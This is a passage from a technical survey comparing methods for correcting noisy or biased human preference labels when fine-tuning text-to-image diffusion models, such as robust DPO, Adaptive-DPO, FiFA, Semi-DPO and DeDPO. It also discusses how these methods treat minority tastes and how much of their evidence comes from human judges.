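Ma and colleagues' reward model, HPSv3, also gives each image a bell curve of possible scores, with a mean and a spread, instead of the single number an ordinary reward model gives. To compare two images, it averages the usual Bradley–Terry probability over both curves.

If A's mean score is 2 points above B's and both spreads are zero, the model predicts that A will win 88% of the time. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5, that prediction falls to about 77%. A label for B is then less improbable, and it moves the two means toward each other only about half as much. The model can also fit contradictory labels by widening the spread instead of changing the means.

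With everything else equal, this change raised accuracy on four sets of test labels:

| Test labels | Ordinary loss | Loss with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| HPD v2 | 85.3% | 85.4% |
| HPDv3 | 76.3% | 76.9% |

The model estimates a spread of scores for each image rather than for each annotator, so it doesn't need to know who made a mistake. But the spread doesn't show why an image is hard to score. A strange painting that divides people and a plain photograph that bored annotators labeled carelessly could get the same wide curve. And if nearly everyone misses the same flaw, the labels agree and give no evidence of the error.

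### Soft labels

A soft label records how likely an image is to win instead of naming a certain winner. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used this idea in a method called SmPO-Diffusion. PickScore scores both images of a pair, and the method turns the difference into a probability p that the higher-scoring one wins. It then multiplies the quantity inside Diffusion-DPO's σ by

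γ · (2p − 1), with γ = 10

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO gives every pair a multiplier of 1. Here, a pair with p = 0.5 has a multiplier of 0, so it has no effect on the generator's training. The multiplier is 1 at p = 0.55 and 2 at p = 0.6.

The method also uses PickScore, instead of the original click, to label the winning image. This removes careless clicks from the fine-tuning data, although PickScore was trained on such clicks. The method assumes that people like two images about equally when their scores are similar.

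SmPO-Diffusion's labels are "soft" only in that a smaller multiplier weakens the push towards the image with the higher PickScore. Training always pushes towards that image, however close the scores are, with no opposing push from people who prefer the other one. With ordinary labels, votes for each image push in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel out once the generator's prediction matches the split of votes.

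Most of the method's improvement came from another change. Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to finished images, while Lu and colleagues estimate the noisy images that the generator would have passed through. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this change alone raised the median ImageReward score from 0.19 to 0.78. Adding soft labels raised it to 0.89, contributing about a sixth of the total gain.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

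If a developer knows the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a version called robust DPO for this case:

robust loss = [(1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Here ε is the flip rate. When it is 20%, the method multiplies the loss for the given label by 1.33 and subtracts 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. Suppose the loss is L with the correct label and M with the wrong one. Four labels in five are correct and each contributes 1.33L − 0.33M, while the fifth is wrong and contributes 1.33M − 0.33L. On average, the M terms cancel, leaving exactly L.

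This guarantee holds only on average. The correction makes each label push the model harder, so the training signal varies more from one label to the next. Unlike in ordinary DPO, the push from a single label never fades to zero. With ε = 20%, it never falls below a third of the largest possible push in ordinary DPO. Wrong labels on similar pairs should counteract this push, but a pair with only one label has no opposing label of its own.

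The developer's choice of ε also decides what happens to a minority. If a share p of labels names A, the corrected share is

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

With p = 78% and ε = 10%, this gives 85%. With ε = 22%, it gives 100%, so the method treats every vote for B as a mistake. That is right if everyone prefers A but votes for B by mistake 22% of the time, but not if 22% of people prefer B.

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that robust DPO builds on an earlier method, conservative DPO, which smooths the labels. Conservative DPO weights the loss for the given label by 1 − ε and adds the loss for the reversed label, weighted by ε, whereas robust DPO subtracts the reversed-label loss. With ε = 22%, conservative DPO moves the target for the same pair from 78% to 66%, while robust DPO moves it to 100%. Conservative DPO therefore makes the generator more cautious but doesn't recover the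 clean preference.

Both methods use one flip rate for the whole dataset, although people are much more likely to choose the wrong image when two images are close in quality. Experiments that flip labels uniformly at random don't test this weakness. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which corrects labels for language models, also relies on this kind of experiment, swapping each pair's winner and loser with the same probability, set between 5% and 30%.

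### Giving suspicious labels less weight

Zhang and colleagues look for doubtful labels during training, so the developer doesn't need to know the flip rate. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, relies on neural networks tending to learn common patterns before they memorize exceptions. If a generator has learned what most labels have in common and still ranks the image labeled worse higher than the other in its pair, the label may be wrong or may express a minority taste.

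The method compares the current generator with running averages of its earlier versions. It computes two numbers for each pair:

- c is high if these versions favor the labeled loser.
- s is the variance of their preferences, so it is high if the versions disagree about how strongly to favor an image.

It multiplies them to get u = s · c, and gives the label a weight of

1 / (1 + k · u)

where k is 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1 for SDXL. With k = 10, a label with u = 0.1 counts half as much as one with u = 0. The method also asks for a larger gap between winner and loser on pairs that it trusts. Zhang and colleagues call the two numbers "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the generator. The method doesn't use the identity of any human.

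Multiplying c and s can leave most of the weight on a label that looks like an obvious mistake. If all versions reject a label strongly and almost equally, with c = 0.95 and s = 0.01, then u is about 0.01 and the label keeps 91% of its weight. This may be rare in practice, since versions from different stages of training probably differ more on pairs where the generator has learned a strong preference.

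Zhang and colleagues tested Adaptive-DPO and robust DPO in the flipping experiment described earlier. These are the ImageReward scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored −0.15 before fine-tuning:

| Added flips | Diffusion-DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO trained with 30% of the labels reversed still scored higher than Diffusion-DPO trained with none reversed. It kept 79% of its gain on these prompts and about 66% on the HPD v2 prompts.

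Robust DPO helped very little, even with random flips, the kind of noise it assumes. Zhang and colleagues write that it doesn't improve results on real data, but their table shows a small improvement over Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL without added flips, robust DPO scored almost the same as Adaptive-DPO (0.93 and 0.95), compared with 0.87 for Diffusion-DPO. Adaptive-DPO's large advantage in the table may therefore be specific to the older, weaker generator.

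Better handling of wrong labels may also not explain all of that advantage. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on only the winning images gave a score of 0.31, so Diffusion-DPO is easy to beat on this measure. The results also depended heavily on the exact formula for the weight. Two other formulas that gave suspicious labels less weight scored 0.21 and 0.07, and the second score is worse than making no correction.

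Zhang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy. They relabeled each pair by majority vote among the human label and four reward models, then trained with ordinary Diffusion-DPO. This scored 0.32. The same four models also scored the finished images, which should have favored the voting method, but Adaptive-DPO did better on ImageReward without using any of them in training. Adaptive-DPO took about 32 hours on eight processors, compared with 25 for Diffusion-DPO and 35 for voting.

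### Selecting a few thousand clear pairs

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, keep only 5,000 of the about 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic's second version. Their method, FiFA, gives each pair a value that increases with the gap between the two images' PickScores, a language model's rating of the prompt, and the prompt's distance from similar prompts. It keeps the pairs with the highest values, normally with no more than five per prompt.

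People can easily disagree about pairs with similar scores, so those labels should be the least reliable. Selecting pairs with a small score gap gave the worst result of the selection rules Yang and colleagues compared. A random selection of the same size also did worse than FiFA, so the smaller dataset alone doesn't explain the improvement.

FiFA, however, uses the absolute value of the gap in PickScore, so a pair gets the same value whether the user chose the higher-scoring image or the lower-scoring one, and the human label is never checked. FiFA removes pairs on which people hesitate or differ in taste, but keeps careless clicks on clear ones. If one label in five is a random click, about 10% of the labels on even the most obvious pairs will be wrong, or 500 of the 5,000.

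With FiFA, fine-tuning SDXL took 18 processor-hours instead of an estimated 1,760. Yang and colleagues generated images for 400 prompts with both the FiFA version and the version trained on the full dataset, and had three people judge each comparison. The judges chose the FiFA version 54.8% of the time and the full-dataset version 37.0% of the time. The two models' average PickScores on the same benchmark were almost identical, at 23.17 and 23.10, so the automatic score reflected little of the difference people saw.

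This comparison doesn't isolate label noise either, because FiFA also favors well-written prompts and the two models had different training settings. FiFA's prompt rating has a separate benefit, since it gives sexual or violent prompts a zero. Training on the full dataset made sexual and other harmful images more common, even for neutral prompts such as "a woman standing", and FiFA made them less common.

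### Relabeling most of the dataset

*Learning from Noisy Preferences* keeps far more pairs but replaces many of their labels. Its method, Semi-DPO, starts with the 176,999 pairs, 21% of the 851,293 in Pick-a-Pic's second version, that passed its committee of five reward models. It trains the generator on these pairs, relabels the rest according to which image the generator now favors, and trains it again on both groups. It does this twice.

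Semi-DPO is unusual in that it can give a pair of images different labels at different stages of denoising. The early steps mostly determine an image's composition, and the later steps mostly determine its details. In the example of the cow and her calf, the image with the better composition can win at the early steps and the one with the better texture at the late steps. This directly addresses the conflict between qualities described in the previous section, as long as the generator can judge each quality at the right stage.

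Both parts of the method raised its scores. After the first round of training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward score of 0.42 with two reward models on the committee and 0.56 with all five. Two rounds of relabeling then raised the score from 0.57 to 0.82, with most of the gain coming from the first.

ImageReward was one of the models used to choose the clean pairs, so these figures are partly circular. A better check is GenEval, an automatic test of whether images contain the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Semi-DPO scored 47.3 and Diffusion-DPO 43.0. On SDXL the scores were much closer, at 58.4 and 58.0. In another test, of how well SDXL images follow detailed prompts, Semi-DPO did better on numbers of objects and complex scenes but worse on colors, shapes and textures.

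### Do filters inherit the labels' bias?

Whether a filter trained on noisy labels can identify the wrong ones depends on the kind of mistake. If 20% of labels are random errors, a reward model still learns to rank the images correctly, and dropping every label that contradicts it raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 100%.

When people share a mistake, the same filter removes correct labels. If 60% of people choose a polished picture because they overlook an extra finger, the filter drops the 40% of labels that were right, and a method that relabels pairs would switch those labels to favor the picture with the extra finger.

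Lu and colleagues defend using PickScore by likening its scores to a cleaned version of Pick-a-Pic's labels. The comparison is reasonable for random clicks, because PickScore averages over thousands of users, but not for flaws that the users missed, because PickScore barely responds to visible faults.

A committee of reward models is safer than a single one only if its members make different mistakes. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from people's choices or rankings, and those people may have missed the same things. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* addresses the related risk that a generator that labels its own training data will reinforce its own errors. It accepts only confident new labels and keeps training on the clean pairs. This should keep the generator consistent with those pairs, but if they share a mistake, the generator will keep learning it.

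Zhang and colleagues use no outside reward models, but their generator still learns from the same labels. It learns common patterns first, and those include mistakes that most people make.

Pham and colleagues offer a stronger remedy, checking a cheap labeler against a small set of trusted human labels. Suppose an AI labels 100,000 pairs and picks the glossier image in 70% of them. Careful annotators then label 1,000 of these pairs, chosen at random, and pick the glossier image in 55% of them, while the AI picked it in 71% of the same 1,000. The AI overstates the preference for gloss by 16 percentage points, so a better estimate for the whole dataset is 54%.

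DeDPO applies the same correction to the training loss:

average loss on all pairs with AI labels + average of (loss with human label − loss with AI label) on the trusted pairs

On average, this equals the loss you would get if people labeled every pair, however biased the AI is. Pham and colleagues report that the method performed as well as training on fully human-labeled data, and sometimes better.

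The correction doesn't require knowing where the AI's errors came from, but it assumes the trusted labels are correct. In the example, each correction from a trusted label counts 100 times as much as an ordinary label, even if it came from a careless click. If the trusted annotators also overlook extra fingers, the method will reproduce their preference. Pham and colleagues' proof that the generator learns quickly also requires a labeler trained on separate data. PickScore doesn't meet this condition on Pick-a-Pic because it was trained on many of the same clicks.

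### What happens to minority tastes?

Consensus filters can also remove honest votes just because most people disagree with them. Zhang and colleagues include "valid but niche preferences" among the labels that Adaptive-DPO should weaken, because they want the generator to follow the general public. That is a legitimate goal for a generator with one style for everyone, but it isn't the same as correcting errors.

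Lu and colleagues don't want a dataset to reduce people's varied preferences to a single winner. But their soft labels come from PickScore, which gives an image the same score for every viewer, so the labels give the minority no influence.

Some labels are so clearly wrong that removing them raises no such problem. *RE-PO* (2025), a method that reduces the weight of doubtful labels when training language models, gives the example of a prompt that asks for only a single number. The answer labeled as the winner gives the right number but then adds a long series of unrelated problems, many with wrong solutions. The losing answer gives the same number and one short explanation. Anyone can check this label against the prompt, but a vote for an anime picture usually has no instruction to check it against.

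The methods treat an honest vote for the less popular image quite differently:

| Method | What usually happens to the vote | Evidence from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| HPDv3's 95% rule | It disappears, either outvoted or with the whole pair | None for the rule itself |
| SmPO-Diffusion | PickScore's choice replaces it | 6 people, 50 prompts |
| Robust DPO | It stays, but the loss treats it as a possible flip | None in Zhang and colleagues' tests |
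| Adaptive-DPO | It counts for less | None |
| FiFA | It stays if the PickScores are far apart | 3 people for each of 400 prompts |
| Semi-DPO | The generator may reverse it | None among its headline results |

A developer who wants to preserve minority tastes needs a record of who gave each label, as do the personal models described earlier. Pick-a-Pic includes this record, but none of the methods in the table uses it.

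### How much of the evidence comes from people?

Human judges have tested only a few of these methods, and none of the tests separated the handling of noisy labels from the method's other changes. In Lu and colleagues' study, six people compared images from four versions of SDXL and chose the one from SmPO-Diffusion 72% of the time and the one from Diffusion-DPO 22% of the time. SmPO-Diffusion's better estimate of the noisy images may explain most of this difference. In Ma and colleagues' test on 100 pairs, people preferred images that HPSv3 had helped to choose over images chosen with ImageReward 87% of the time. This result reflects HPSv3's data and larger network as well as its treatment of uncertainty.

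Automatic scores are cheaper, but they tend to be higher for a method trained to agree with the scorer. Lu and colleagues tried five models as the source of their soft labels. Labels from PickScore gave the best PickScore, labels from HPSv2.1 gave the best HPSv2.1 score, and labels from a model that rates beauty gave the best beauty score. The other two models didn't follow this pattern. Still, a higher score from a model that helped choose the labels is weak evidence that people will like the images more.

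Even a test with many human judges can hide the loss of a minority's taste. If 78% of the judges prefer photorealistic images and 22% prefer anime, a corrected generator that makes only photorealistic images can win 78% of comparisons with one that makes only anime. To find out whether a method removed mistakes or a taste, researchers would have to report results separately for people who preferred each style before fine-tuning.
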